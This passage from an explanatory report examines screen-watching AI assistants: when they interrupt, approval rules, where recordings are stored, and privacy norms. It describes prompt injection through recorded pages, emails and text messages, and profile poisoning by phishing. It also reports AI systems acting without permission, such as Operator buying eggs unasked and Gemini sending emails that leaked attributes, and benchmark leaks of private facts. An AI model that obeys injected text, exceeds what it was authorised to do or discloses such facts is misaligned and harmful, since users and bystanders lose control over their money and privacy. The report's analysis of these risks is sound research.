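The user who wanted to learn by doing faced the extra risk of interruption with no gain in F1, which went from 0.392 to 0.389. This user wanted help at only 10 of 285 test moments, so one or two decisions could noticeably change the score. The result therefore doesn't show that Coco can't learn such a preference, but people who rarely want help also give an assistant few examples to learn from. For the user who wanted few notifications, giving the model a description of their preferences produced a score of 0.324, well above the 0.212 it reached by learning. People who want to be left alone may do better to choose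 that in a setting than to wait for the assistant to learn it.

### Timing in real work

Real behaviour is harder to predict than the decisions of simulated users. The recordings in Tang and colleagues' ProAgentBench contain 28,528 events, about a quarter of which involved an AI model. The model being tested must predict from the previous five minutes of activity whether the person is about to use AI and, if so, for what.

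The best untrained model, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right 64.4% of the time about when people would turn to AI. The scores imply that they did so at half of the test moments, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Most of the models predicted it far too often. GPT-4o-mini caught 96% of the moments when somebody turned to AI, but only 53% of its positive predictions were right. Coco's observer made the opposite error before adaptation, catching only 17% of the moments when its simulated users wanted help. The studies used different models and instructions, but together they suggest that we can learn little about a user from how readily an untrained model interrupts.

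Even DeepSeek-V3.2 would have offered help at 52% of the moments when people didn't turn to AI. These moments are more common in ordinary use than in the test. If they made up three quarters of all moments, as they do in the full set of events, only about a third of the model's offers would come when someone did turn to AI. That estimate is probably too low, because the moments Tang and colleagues chose for this part of the test were deliberately ones that looked like requests for help, and they left out easy ones, such as periods of inactivity.

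Training the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 741 examples from the real recordings raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 74.0%. Training it on the same number of artificial examples raised its accuracy to 62.1%. Asking models to reason step by step before answering had mixed results, partly because the models imagined problems the user might have later and offered help with those.

The models were worse at predicting what kind of help a person would want. Without training or a long-term memory, the best result was 38.2%. Always guessing "information retrieval" might do nearly as well, since 35.1% of the recorded uses of AI were searches for information. An assistant that predicts at this level could reasonably ask whether the user wants help, but it would rarely have good reason to start a particular task.

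ProAgentBench is a set of recordings, so it can show when people opened a chatbot but not whether they wanted an assistant to offer help. Someone who opened one may not have wanted an interruption a minute earlier, and someone who didn't might have welcomed an offer. Only a trial in which an assistant makes offers and people respond can tell these cases apart.

### Acting, and asking for approval

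Shaikh and colleagues' SleepWalk demo acts directly on LongNAP's predictions through an existing computer-use agent, a program that operates a computer by clicking and typing. The researchers did not report a test of it. Even among LongNAP's most confident predictions, only about a quarter matched what the person did next, and a match would not show that the person wanted software to do it for them. Such predictions may be enough to justify opening a window, but they are a weak basis for sending a message.

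Commercial products deal with the problem mainly by asking for permission, but they differ in which actions require it. Work, an agent from the French AI company Mistral, waits for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in a connected tool, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*. This rule is easy to understand and doesn't depend on a model's judgement of risk. But it requires the same approval for a new calendar entry, which the user can quickly delete, as for an email that they can't take back.

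According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, users can choose whether the assistant may only read from a connected app, take low-risk actions in it, or take all actions. Users may be able to choose the last option for an individual app, but not for their whole account. An action may need additional review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. OpenAI's examples include sending an invitation, deleting a file, changing who has access to something and making a purchase. C_FP is high in most of these cases, so the policy roughly follows the interruption rule. However, somebody still has to classify each action correctly, and the same kind of action can carry very different risks. For example, emailing every client is riskier than emailing a spouse about dinner.

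According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, agents that companies build in ChatGPT need human approval by default before they write to other services, but the person who builds an agent can change this. An employee who uses the agent may therefore be relying on a colleague's judgment about which actions are safe.

Some actions are too risky for an assistant to take even with approval. According to the American retirement organisation AARP, OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, launched in 2025, to refuse tasks such as bank transfers and to ask before making a purchase or sending an email. AARP also reported that an earlier OpenAI agent, Operator, spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking the Washington Post columnist who was testing it. An approval step would have let the columnist see the price first.

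Asking for approval works less well when the user's request is vague. OpenAI advises users of ChatGPT agent against prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything." A request like that sets no clear limit on the agent, and the user may have to judge dozens of actions without having decided what they wanted done.

Each request for approval is also an interruption. Tang and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms lead people to ignore an assistant or switch it off. Frequent approval requests could similarly lead users to click "yes" without reading, so the requests would no longer protect them when the assistant proposed something expensive. Asking less often about reversible actions would help users stay attentive to the actions that matter.

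Users also need control over actions a proactive assistant has planned but not yet taken. *Proactive AI* (2026) proposes that they should be able to inspect pending actions, the reasons for them, and the assistant's decisions to stay silent. They should also be able to cancel a planned contact, and the assistant should observe quiet hours and limits on how often it contacts them. Coco's ordinary interface already lets users review past suggestions and the examples behind each rule it has learned, and a revised rule takes effect only after they approve it. Shao and colleagues turned off editing during the week-long study to measure what Coco learned by itself. Several participants said they wanted to see more of what it had learned and have a larger role in teaching it.

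## Where recordings are kept, who can reach them and how they are reused

Coco keeps what it learns on its user's computer, where the user can look through it. Other tools send recordings to a company's servers or to the user's employer. Control over the recordings then depends on that organisation's rules and how well it follows them.

Suppose a recorder takes a screenshot of a friend's wedding invitation. Microsoft's Recall would save it on the user's PC. OpenAI's Chronicle would have sent it to the company's servers and saved a written summary on the user's Mac. On an American employee's work laptop at Meta, it could have ended up in a collection of training data that all of the company's staff could open, as Meta discovered in June 2026. The friend would have had no say in any of these cases.

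### Recall and storage on the PC

Recall is a Windows 11 feature that lets people search for things they have seen on their computer. It takes a screenshot every few seconds, recognises the text in it and saves both in a database. At one screenshot every five seconds, an eight-hour day could produce 5,760. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context*, a chip in the PC does all the processing and no screenshot data leaves the machine, so Microsoft receives nothing from Recall that it could train a model on. The screenshots stay until the user deletes them or they reach a limit on age or storage space.

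Microsoft's original 2024 design for Windows Recall left the database unencrypted. Security researcher Alexander Hagenah wrote a program called TotalRecall to show that an attacker could extract its contents, and Microsoft put the feature on hold that June, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. Any malicious program that got onto the PC could have found the owner's whole screen history in one place.

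The version that Microsoft released in April 2025 encrypts the database and handles the keys in an enclave, an area of memory that ordinary programs can't read. To see their history, users must also identify themselves through Windows Hello, which checks a face or fingerprint. Someone who steals the laptop and copies the database now gets only encrypted data.

However, Recall has to decrypt screenshots to show them to the user, and it passes them to a separate program for display. In March 2026, Hagenah reported to Microsoft that this program runs outside the enclave and lacks several protections against interference. Once the user has signed in through Windows Hello, other software running under the same account could obtain the decrypted screenshots and text, even without administrator rights. Hagenah called the enclave itself "rock solid".

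Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, saying the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". It pointed to its published description, which says programs outside the enclave "never directly receive access to snapshots or encryption keys". According to TechSpot, Microsoft also cited a time limit on each sign-in and a defence against rapid repeated requests. Hagenah replied that a program could get around the time limit.

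The two sides mostly agree about where the data goes but disagree about whether Recall should protect users from other software running under their own account. The main security boundaries in Windows have traditionally separated users from each other and from administrators. A malicious program that runs as the user can usually read that user's documents and take its own screenshots. By that standard, Hagenah's program doesn't get any data that Windows was designed to keep from it.

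This defence is less convincing for Recall than for most software. A malicious program that takes its own screenshots captures only what appears after it is installed, while Recall's database also gives it what Recall saved earlier, already searchable. Microsoft also says the design restricts "latent malware trying to ride along with a user authentication", which closely resembles what Hagenah demonstrated. The claim may be literally true, because "restricts" is weaker than "prevents", but most users would probably expect more protection than that.

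Hagenah also reported being able to extract screenshots, read some metadata and delete Recall's data without signing in through Windows Hello. If that is right, the limits on each sign-in can't protect those screenshots and metadata. The redesign is still a large improvement on the 2024 version, because an attacker generally has to be running software on the machine while the owner is using it.

The database also contains what other people wrote to the owner. In May 2025, the encrypted messaging app Signal blocked Recall from capturing its conversations, as Schneier on Security's *Signal Blocks Windows Recall* (2025) notes. It did so by repurposing a copyright protection tool normally used to stop people from copying films off the screen. Signal's encryption protects a message in transit, but not a screenshot of it on the recipient's computer. Without the block, a message that the sender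 had set to disappear could stay in the database for months. The block works only in Signal's own app and only as long as Windows enforces it. Recall would still capture the wedding invitation if the friends used an app without such a block.

### Chronicle and processing on OpenAI's servers

Chronicle was an optional feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for Mac users on the $100-a-month Pro plan or above. It took screenshots and sent selected ones to OpenAI's servers, where a model summarised them. It also sent text extracted from these screenshots, the times, and the locations of files on the computer.

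Computer History replaced Chronicle in August 2026. The table compares the terms OpenAI published for Chronicle with the terms for Computer History reported in *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS* (Hall and Tarre, 2026).

| | Chronicle | Computer History |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Screenshots | Clicks, typing, shortcuts, switches between apps, and context from the Mac's accessibility functions |
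| Time on the Mac | Up to 6 hours | Up to 48 hours |
| Where a model writes the memories | OpenAI's servers | OpenAI's servers |
| Raw data on the servers afterwards | None, unless the law requires it | None, unless the law requires it |
| Training on raw data sent for that step | No | No |
| Finished memories | Unencrypted text files on the Mac | Unencrypted text files on the Mac |

OpenAI's documentation said that Chronicle would delete captures more than six hours old while it was running. It was unclear whether the latest captures would still be deleted if the user quit the program.

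The ban on training also has a limit, because it keeps the picture of the wedding invitation out of the training data but not necessarily a description of it. For example, the model might summarise the invitation in a memory file. If the user asks ChatGPT weeks later to help plan their June, and the software adds that memory to the prompt, the summary becomes part of a conversation. By default, OpenAI may use individual users' conversations to improve its models. Computer History may also add the recorded events themselves to a chat.

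Users can opt out of training, but only for new conversations. Deleting the memory file does not delete the earlier chat, which the user has to delete separately. OpenAI then removes the chat within 30 days, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it or has already detached it from the account.

OpenAI warns that other programs running under the same Mac account may be able to read the memory files. Hagenah's criticism of Recall concerned software that waits for the user to sign in, whereas the memory files don't need to be unlocked. However, they hold less than a database of screenshots would. A summary might record that a friend is getting married in June, while a screenshot would also show the friend's exact words and whatever else was on the screen.

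Recall and Chronicle therefore protect against different people. Recall doesn't give Microsoft the pictures, but it leaves a large record on the PC. Chronicle kept raw data on the Mac only briefly, but users had to trust OpenAI's account of what happened on its servers because they couldn't check it.

Computer History gives users more control over what it collects. They can choose which apps and websites to include, pause collection, and delete the last ten minutes, hour or day, or everything. It never includes private browsing. OpenAI tells users to turn it off during conversations with other people unless those people have expressly agreed. Few users are likely to do this reliably, because messages arrive at any time and asking every sender for permission would be awkward. The Next Web similarly complained that OpenAI knew Chronicle would capture things it shouldn't and left users to deal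 with the problem.

Neither Chronicle nor Computer History was available in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland at launch. Chronicle became available there in June 2026, according to *Now in Europe*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. OpenAI opened Computer History to Business customers there a week after launching it elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026).

OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* also describes a much narrower way to share a screen in ChatGPT's Mac app. The app captures nothing until the user presses both Command keys, then attaches a picture of the front window, and any text the window makes available, to a chat. The user can ask about an error message this way, but can't find a document they had open yesterday.

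### Assistants that work in the cloud

Muse and Dots don't need to record the user's screen, because they read the accounts the user connects. Connecting a Gmail account to either one gives a second company access to mail that Google already holds. Google's Gemini Spark doesn't give another company access, but it does use the mail for a new purpose.

Disconnecting an account stops the assistant from reading more of it, but doesn't necessarily erase the notes and drafts the assistant has already made. Opting out of training doesn't necessarily delete stored conversations either, since a company can keep a conversation for years without training on it. Anyone comparing these products has to check the terms for training, storage and staff access separately, because good terms on one don't guarantee good terms on the others.

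A few protections don't depend on the company keeping its promises about the data it holds. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a Dot pay for things with a substitute for the user's card number, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes. The user checks the seller, the items and the total, then approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. The Dot can't leak the real card number because it never receives it. Nothing similar would work for email, because an assistant has to read a message to answer it.

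Products also close or change hands, so a person who has spent a year teaching an assistant about themselves can lose that work or find that a company they didn't choose now runs the product. Meta bought Limitless, formerly Rewind, in December 2025, and Limitless's Mac app, which recorded users' screens, shut down. OpenAI scheduled its Atlas browser to stop working on 9 August 2026 and told users to save their data first, since their browsing history would not move to the replacement automatically.

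### Meta's recording of its employees

Users can decline these products, but employees may have less choice about software on their work computers. In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it was installing software on those computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), collected recordings to train AI agents that could operate a computer for anyone, rather than to help the employees who produced them. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), the announcement said that AI models were already good at research and coding but still had trouble with basic tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

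Meta's tracking software would run only on a list of work apps and websites, which the company didn't make public, and Meta would use the data only to train models, according to The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers to capture mouse movements*. Meta also said it had safeguards for sensitive content and would not use the recordings in performance reviews.

Employees asked how the software would avoid recording their health and financial information, since the list included Gmail. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, suggested that they might not want to check personal email at work, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. When asked about opting out, he said there was no way to do so on a work laptop. Meta didn't use the software in Europe, where privacy and employment laws are stricter.

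Other objections concerned passwords, credit card details and immigration documents. Some employees also feared that they were training their replacements. Bosworth had written of a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them, and in the same week Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. This doesn't show that MCI was connected to the layoffs, but it explains why the company's account reassured few employees.

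Employers already record some computer activity for security and technical support. LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) quotes Jean Gan, head of legal compliance at a logistics company, who argued that using such records to train a commercial AI system is a new purpose and would usually need a new legal basis. An anonymous source told LeadDev that employees would do much of their real work on other devices. If so, compulsory recording would produce worse training data, because it would miss the work people wanted to keep private.

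According to Quartz (2026), Mark Zuckerberg defended the programme at a staff meeting, arguing that AI models improve by being exposed to skilled people at work. The ProAgentBench results give some support to the idea that real recordings are valuable, but Meta could have asked for volunteers.

In early June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes and allowed some to request exemptions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026). An employee can pause the recording before opening a tax form, but not before an unexpected personal message appears. A petition against the programme grew from more than 1,500 signatures to more than 1,800.

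Reports in May suggested that Meta's MCI programme collected more data than the company had described and stored it without encryption, according to TechNadu's *Meta Pauses Model Capability Initiative (MCI) Over Data Security Concerns*. On 18 June, Meta learned that staff throughout the company could open the recordings, and its first attempt to fix this failed, according to Outlook Business. Meta paused the programme on 22 June. The exposed material reportedly included private conversations, transcriptions and performance data (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). It reportedly also included one employee's tax and medical records, according to HR Brew.

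According to People Matters, Meta rated the incident SEV 2, on a scale where SEV 0 is the most serious, and said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Meta said this while announcing its investigation, so the statement is weak evidence that no employee had done so.

The exposed performance data also shows that a promise about how recordings will be used does little to protect what they contain. Meta had said that it wouldn't use MCI in performance reviews, and there is no evidence that it did. But a screen recorder captures any review a manager has open, and anyone with access to the recordings can then read it.

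In mid-September, Business Standard reported that MCI was still suspended. Meta had not cancelled it, but indicated that taking part would be optional if it came back. The company has not said whether it trained any models on the recordings. If it did, deleting the recordings wouldn't undo the training, and employees would have no practical way to find out what a model had learned from them.

### Attacks through what the assistant reads

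Encryption and access rules can keep people from opening a recording, but they don't prevent harmful text from getting into it. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material that a model reads, and the model follows that text as an instruction. This can happen because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as parts of the same input. Developers train models to follow only the user's instructions, but the models sometimes follow the inserted text anyway.

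OpenAI warned that both Chronicle and Computer History increase the risk of prompt injection, such as Codex following malicious instructions on a website. When a user asks an assistant about one document, only the text in that document can mislead it, but a screen recorder also collects text from advertisements, comments and emails, including pages that the user opened by accident and closed immediately. The attack could also take effect days later, if a summary carried the malicious instructions into a memory file and the model read them while working on a task for which it had permission to change files or send messages.

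The harm depends on what the assistant can do without approval. In August, OpenAI added a way for ChatGPT to read, search and send text messages on a Mac. Anyone with the user's phone number can therefore send text that the model may read. By default, ChatGPT asks the user to approve each message and its recipients, which should stop most attempts to make it send something. Approval wouldn't help if a malicious message led the model to leave an important message out of a summary, because the user would have nothing to approve.

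An outsider can also put false information into a profile without giving the model any instructions. One General User Model inferred its user's interests from a phishing email in their inbox, a fraudulent message that showed only what the sender wanted. A filter that looked for hidden commands might have missed the email, because it may not have contained any.

Suppose an email offers the user an investment, and the profile then records that the user wants to invest. Other programs that search the profile would see this entry but not necessarily the email behind it. An assistant might then recommend a similar investment, and the user would have more reason to trust the recommendation than the email.

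Repeated emails could make the error worse, because the model may raise its confidence when propositions agree, as it did with the ice cream recipes. It might treat five emails from the same fraudster as five pieces of evidence, even though they have one source and the user may have ignored them all.

Users of Shaikh and colleagues' system can delete a false proposition, but they have to notice it first, and a plausible one, such as an interest in investing, is easy to miss. A system could instead record who wrote each piece of text and treat a stranger's email as evidence about the user only if the user responds to it. This would leave out some true information, such as the user's interest in a job offer they have read but not yet answered.

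### Processing on the user's own machine

On-device processing runs the model on the user's own machine, so raw recordings need not leave it. The main difficulty is that large models need more memory than most personal computers have. Shaikh and colleagues designed General User Models to keep all data on the user's device, with a local model if the hardware was good enough, but they ran the text model they used, Llama 3.3, on secure servers.

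Shao and colleagues ran Coco's observer on one consumer graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090. It also runs on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work. In their benchmark, a Qwen model with 35 billion weights, of which it uses about 3 billion at a time, scored slightly lower after prompt adaptation than the 9-billion-weight model from their week-long study (an average F1 of 0.433, against 0.483). A bigger model therefore isn't always better at deciding when to offer help. But they tested only models that could run locally, so their results can't show how much accuracy users lose by avoiding the cloud.

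To help the observer keep up with a constant stream of screenshots, Coco discards near-duplicates. It keeps the first and last screenshots in each batch, and an intermediate one only if it differs enough from the last one kept. Coco attaches the clicks and keystrokes from a discarded screenshot to the next one it keeps. With fewer near-duplicates taking up memory, the model can reuse more of its earlier calculations. In a test on the DGX Spark, the share it could reuse rose from 26.7% to 45.2%.

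Learning from the user's reactions needs the same hardware, so Coco postpones it. Small updates can begin after a minute without activity, but larger ones wait for a longer break or for the user to turn observation off. If the user comes back and needs the model, Coco pauses the update and resumes it later.

In the study, the screenshots, descriptions and memory stayed on each participant's machine. The researchers collected only the reactions and requests for help used to calculate Coco's F1 scores. This protected the participants, but the researchers couldn't see what was on the screen when Coco made a bad offer. To study in detail what Coco had learned, they had to use one researcher's own records.

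When an assistant processes recordings locally, the company has no central collection of them. It can't train on users' screenshots, its employees can't browse them, an access mistake like Meta's can't expose them, and a thief can't steal thousands of people's histories by breaking into one server.

Running the model locally doesn't protect users from malicious software on their own machine, as the dispute over Recall shows. Coco's memory might be more useful to an attacker than a set of screenshots, because it already contains conclusions about the user. Like a cloud model, a local model can follow a malicious instruction on a web page or mistake a phishing email for a sign of its owner's interests.

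Some information may still leave the machine when the assistant carries out a task. When Coco's observer decides to help, it passes recent context to an execution agent, which does the task and can search the memory for more. If that agent runs on a company's servers, the context and anything the agent retrieves go there. The screenshot of the wedding invitation would stay on the PC, but the company could still learn that the user is going to a wedding, has no suit and is short of money.

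Shao and colleagues also warn that others could use a tool like Coco for surveillance, and say that anyone who deploys one must get explicit consent that the user can withdraw. Local processing gives little protection when somebody else controls the computer. Meta's software ran on company-owned laptops, and an employer can set its software to send summaries anywhere. At home, a partner who knows the password to a shared computer may be able to read the profile without sending anything over the internet.

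## What a profile reveals and when sharing it is inappropriate

A profile can harm the person it describes even if nobody steals it. A language model can infer things the user never disclosed, such as an illness or a religion, from text about something else. An assistant can also learn a fact for a good reason and then repeat it to somebody who shouldn't hear it. Encryption prevents neither problem, because the assistant has to read the data to work.

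### What models infer from ordinary text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that language models can infer personal attributes from online comments. The researchers read 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and labelled what they could about eight attributes, such as age, income and place of birth. Nine language models then guessed the attributes from the comments alone. The best model's first guess matched the label about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched about 95% of the time. In one example, a commenter complained about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 deduced that they came from Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

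The labels were careful guesses by human readers, since nobody asked the Reddit users. The test therefore shows that a model can match a patient human reader, who could also search the web in the hardest cases. The bigger change is in speed and cost, as Staab and colleagues estimate that the models worked 240 times faster than people and at a hundredth of the cost.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had better evidence of who the users were. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and recorded each person's age group, gender and country. They used Llama 3.3, the text model behind General User Models, to remove messages it identified as explicitly stating these details, then to try to infer the details from the remaining messages. The scores below are average F1 scores,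 weighted by group size.

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 | Always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age group | 0.51 | 0.23 |

When the model correctly identified someone's country or gender, it had usually reached its final answer within the first 5% of their messages. Some of this is unsurprising, since someone in this group who writes in Portuguese is probably Brazilian. Zaman and Garimella give conflicting accounts of whether they removed place names, which would affect the country score most.

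The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to label people who asked technical questions as men and people who used fluent English as Americans. It correctly identified only half of the women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. A profile can therefore expose people who fit these stereotypes and misdescribe those who don't.

Models' accuracy on more sensitive attributes is harder to judge. For 212 of the Indian participants, the model scored 0.71 on religion. But if four in five of them were Hindu, as in India as a whole, always guessing Hindu would also have scored 0.71. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model's first guess about mental health attributes was right 74.6% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.3% of the time. Those 240 conversations were artificial, so they may contain clearer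 clues than real ones.

Removing somebody's name doesn't necessarily hide who they are. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents web search and descriptions of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with names and links removed. The agents correctly identified 226 people and got 25 wrong, for $1 to $4 per person. All 338 had publicly linked their forum accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so people who try to stay anonymous should be harder to identify. In a more realistic test, an agent appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

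An assistant that reads someone's screen has far more information about them than a few years of forum comments would provide. It also has to make some inferences to be useful. For example, it has to infer from a wedding invitation that the user might need a suit before it can offer to find one. The difficulty is deciding which inferences it should make and who should learn of them.

### Contextual integrity

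In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum argues that sharing information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, a doctor may send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer.

The theory describes each flow of information with five parameters. Three are the sender, the recipient and the subject, who is the person the information is about. The fourth is the type of information, such as a diagnosis or a salary. The fifth is the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information is shared, such as in confidence or with the subject's consent. Changing any one of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable.

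Suppose an assistant reads a user's calendar and finds an appointment at a fertility clinic on Thursday at 2 p.m. The appointment clashes with a meeting, so the assistant writes to a colleague to move the meeting. The table compares the assistant's use of the calendar with two messages it could send.

| | Reading the calendar | "They'll be at the fertility clinic" | "Could we meet at 4 instead?" |
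|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user | The assistant, for the user | The assistant, for the user |
| Recipient | The assistant | A colleague | A colleague |
| Subject | The user | The user | The user |
| Type | Health appointment | Health appointment | Availability |
| Transmission principle | Use it to manage the schedule | The user hasn't agreed | Share what the meeting requires |
| Appropriate? | Yes | No | Yes |

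Reading the appointment is fine because the user connected the calendar to let the assistant manage their schedule. Telling the colleague about the clinic breaks the norm, even though the statement is true and nobody hacked anything. The last message avoids the problem by sharing a different type of information. If the colleague were also a close friend and the user had asked the assistant to explain, mentioning the clinic could be appropriate.

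People seem to judge information by where it goes. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, 18 regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their own chats. On a five-point scale, their average comfort was 3.75 if the AI company used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if another company's software used it to take actions. Even when participants rated an inference as accurate, they sometimes saw little use in the system knowing it, as with 23 of 166 such inferences. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

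### Do assistants respect these norms?

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could follow such norms when writing messages for a user. The study used ten artificial people, each with about 147 facts about subjects such as health, money and legal trouble, and about 46 tasks, such as asking a bank for a loan or negotiating with a landlord. GPT-5 played three people with different attitudes to privacy and, in each role, labelled which facts each task required and which would be inappropriate to share. The study used only the labels on which all three agreed.

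Each model received all the facts in its prompt and wrote five versions of every message. The table shows the share of facts that each model revealed at least once where it shouldn't have, and the average share of necessary facts that it included.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
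| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

One message gave a financial aid office the date the user's blood pressure medication was increased. Another told a landlord that the user had lost their nursing licence. Models often selected the right subject but the wrong amount of detail. GPT-5's messages to the financial aid office, for instance, included 82% of the necessary financial facts but also leaked 14% of the unnecessary ones.

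These figures don't mean that a quarter of GPT-5's messages contained a leak. A fact counts as leaked if it slips out even once across dozens of tasks. With one task and one attempt, GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of facts. After 40 tasks the figure was 9.6%, and with five attempts at each task it was 25%. If a fact has a probability p of appearing in any one message, and the messages are independent, then:

P(at least one leak in n messages) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

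If each message independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking a particular fact, the chance of at least one leak in 100 messages is about 10%. An assistant that writes for someone every day could therefore eventually leak the fact, even if each message is very unlikely to contain it.

The test may overstate the problem. Its prompt, based on the one ChatGPT used, told models that the memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed", which encourages them to use irrelevant facts. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also points out that the published data lacks many of the labels, making the results hard to reproduce. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, but later tests have found similar failures. In *CI-Work*, a benchmark of workplace tasks by Fu, Qin and colleagues, AI agents broke the norms in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases.

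An assistant can sometimes reveal a sensitive fact by combining memories that don't reveal it individually. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment and, in another session, mentions the code used to book it. Later, the user comes across a public directory showing that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. None of these sessions alone reveals that the user is going to counselling there on that date. But when the user asks for a packing list for the next appointment, the assistant may combine the information and mention the programme.

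Yang and colleagues built 288 such cases and gave them to six memory systems, each of which passed at most five items to a small Qwen model. The model was instructed not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need, but it still stated the full connection in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. The researchers counted a case only if at least two of three answers linked the user to the service, the place and the date, so these figures exclude many partial disclosures.

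Commercial assistants can make this kind of mistake too. For *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) invented two people with 83 personal attributes and used their identities to chat with five assistants in June and July 2026. Gemini was the only one that sent emails by itself during the tests. Its emails revealed 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, including a miscarriage and the user's immigration status, although the conversations that led to the emails didn't mention them. The test used deliberately crafted content, so it shows that such leaks are possible but not how often they happen in ordinary email.

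Training can make a model leak less private information or more. The method in *It Takes Two* (2026) cut the share of facts in the CIMemories benchmark that a Qwen model with 4 billion weights leaked after 48 tasks from about 26% to less than 5%. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can lead it to include private matters, such as an inheritance dispute, in a visa application.

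### The privacy filter in General User Models

Shaikh and colleagues used contextual integrity to design the privacy filter, which they call the audit step, in General User Models. When a new observation arrives, the filter searches the user's profile for propositions about what the user shares and with whom. A language model then answers five questions about the observation: whether the user is disclosing anything new, what type of data it is, whom it is about, who will receive it, and whether it should go any further. If the last answer is no, the software discards the observation before generating any propositions from it.

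In one example, a computer science professor types a banking password. The profile already contains the propositions that he is careful with login details and discusses money only with his spouse, so the filter blocks the observation. It lets through a work email about a conference.

The 18 participants in the email study could flag any proposition that violated their privacy preferences. They flagged 7 of the 180 propositions from the full system, or about 4%. At that rate, a profile with 1,000 propositions would contain about 39 that its owner didn't want there. Two people flagged five of the seven. One was surprised that the profile named their friends, and the other objected to propositions based on a phishing email.

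That is a fairly good result for an automatic filter, but it doesn't show how much the filter helped. Shaikh and colleagues didn't compare the profiles with unfiltered ones or report how many harmless observations the filter blocked. Each person also saw only ten propositions from the full system.

In the five-day screen recording trial, the filter took one participant's reading about certain sensitive topics and discussing them with others as a sign that it could store them. The participant disagreed, saying that the standard for storing something should be stricter than their behaviour implied. They also wanted to be able to audit the filter itself.

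Contextual integrity supports this objection. Somebody who tells a friend about their depression shares it with one person, who will probably keep it private, but software that stores it adds it to a profile that other programs may later search. Being willing to tell the friend is little evidence that the person would agree to the storage. The filter's assumption works for passwords, which people hardly ever share, but fails for subjects that people discuss only with those they trust.

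The filter also checks only what goes into the profile. It could correctly admit the fertility appointment, which the assistant needs to manage the calendar, but the assistant could still include the appointment in a message to a colleague. And because the filter checks observations as they arrive, it could admit the date, the booking code and the clinic directory separately without detecting what they reveal together.

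### People who never agreed

The participant who saw their friends named in the profile had agreed to take part, but the friends had not. The filter takes into account whom the data is about, but whether it keeps the data depends on the user's habits, not the friend's wishes. Even the professor's profile contains a statement about his spouse, and the filter needs that statement to protect him.

A bystander generally has less protection than the user. They may not know that the profile exists, in which case they can't correct a mistake in it or ask for its deletion. If a friend writes that they are getting divorced, the user's assistant may store this and infer that the friend is short of money. In the test of Gemini's emails, the leaked attributes included the names of family members.

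Larger collections have the same problem. The phone recordings that Shaikh and colleagues used to train their next-action predictors included messages. They recommend running the software on the user's own equipment, which keeps those messages away from a company, but the people who wrote them still aren't asked for consent.

An assistant that ignored everything other people write couldn't remind the user to answer a friend's invitation. A less restrictive rule would let it use such messages for the task at hand without storing inferences about the sender. For example, it could remember that the user has to reply by Friday, but not that the friend is getting divorced. It would then be less useful for some things the user might reasonably want, such as choosing a thoughtful present.

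### Forgetting that the recorder is on

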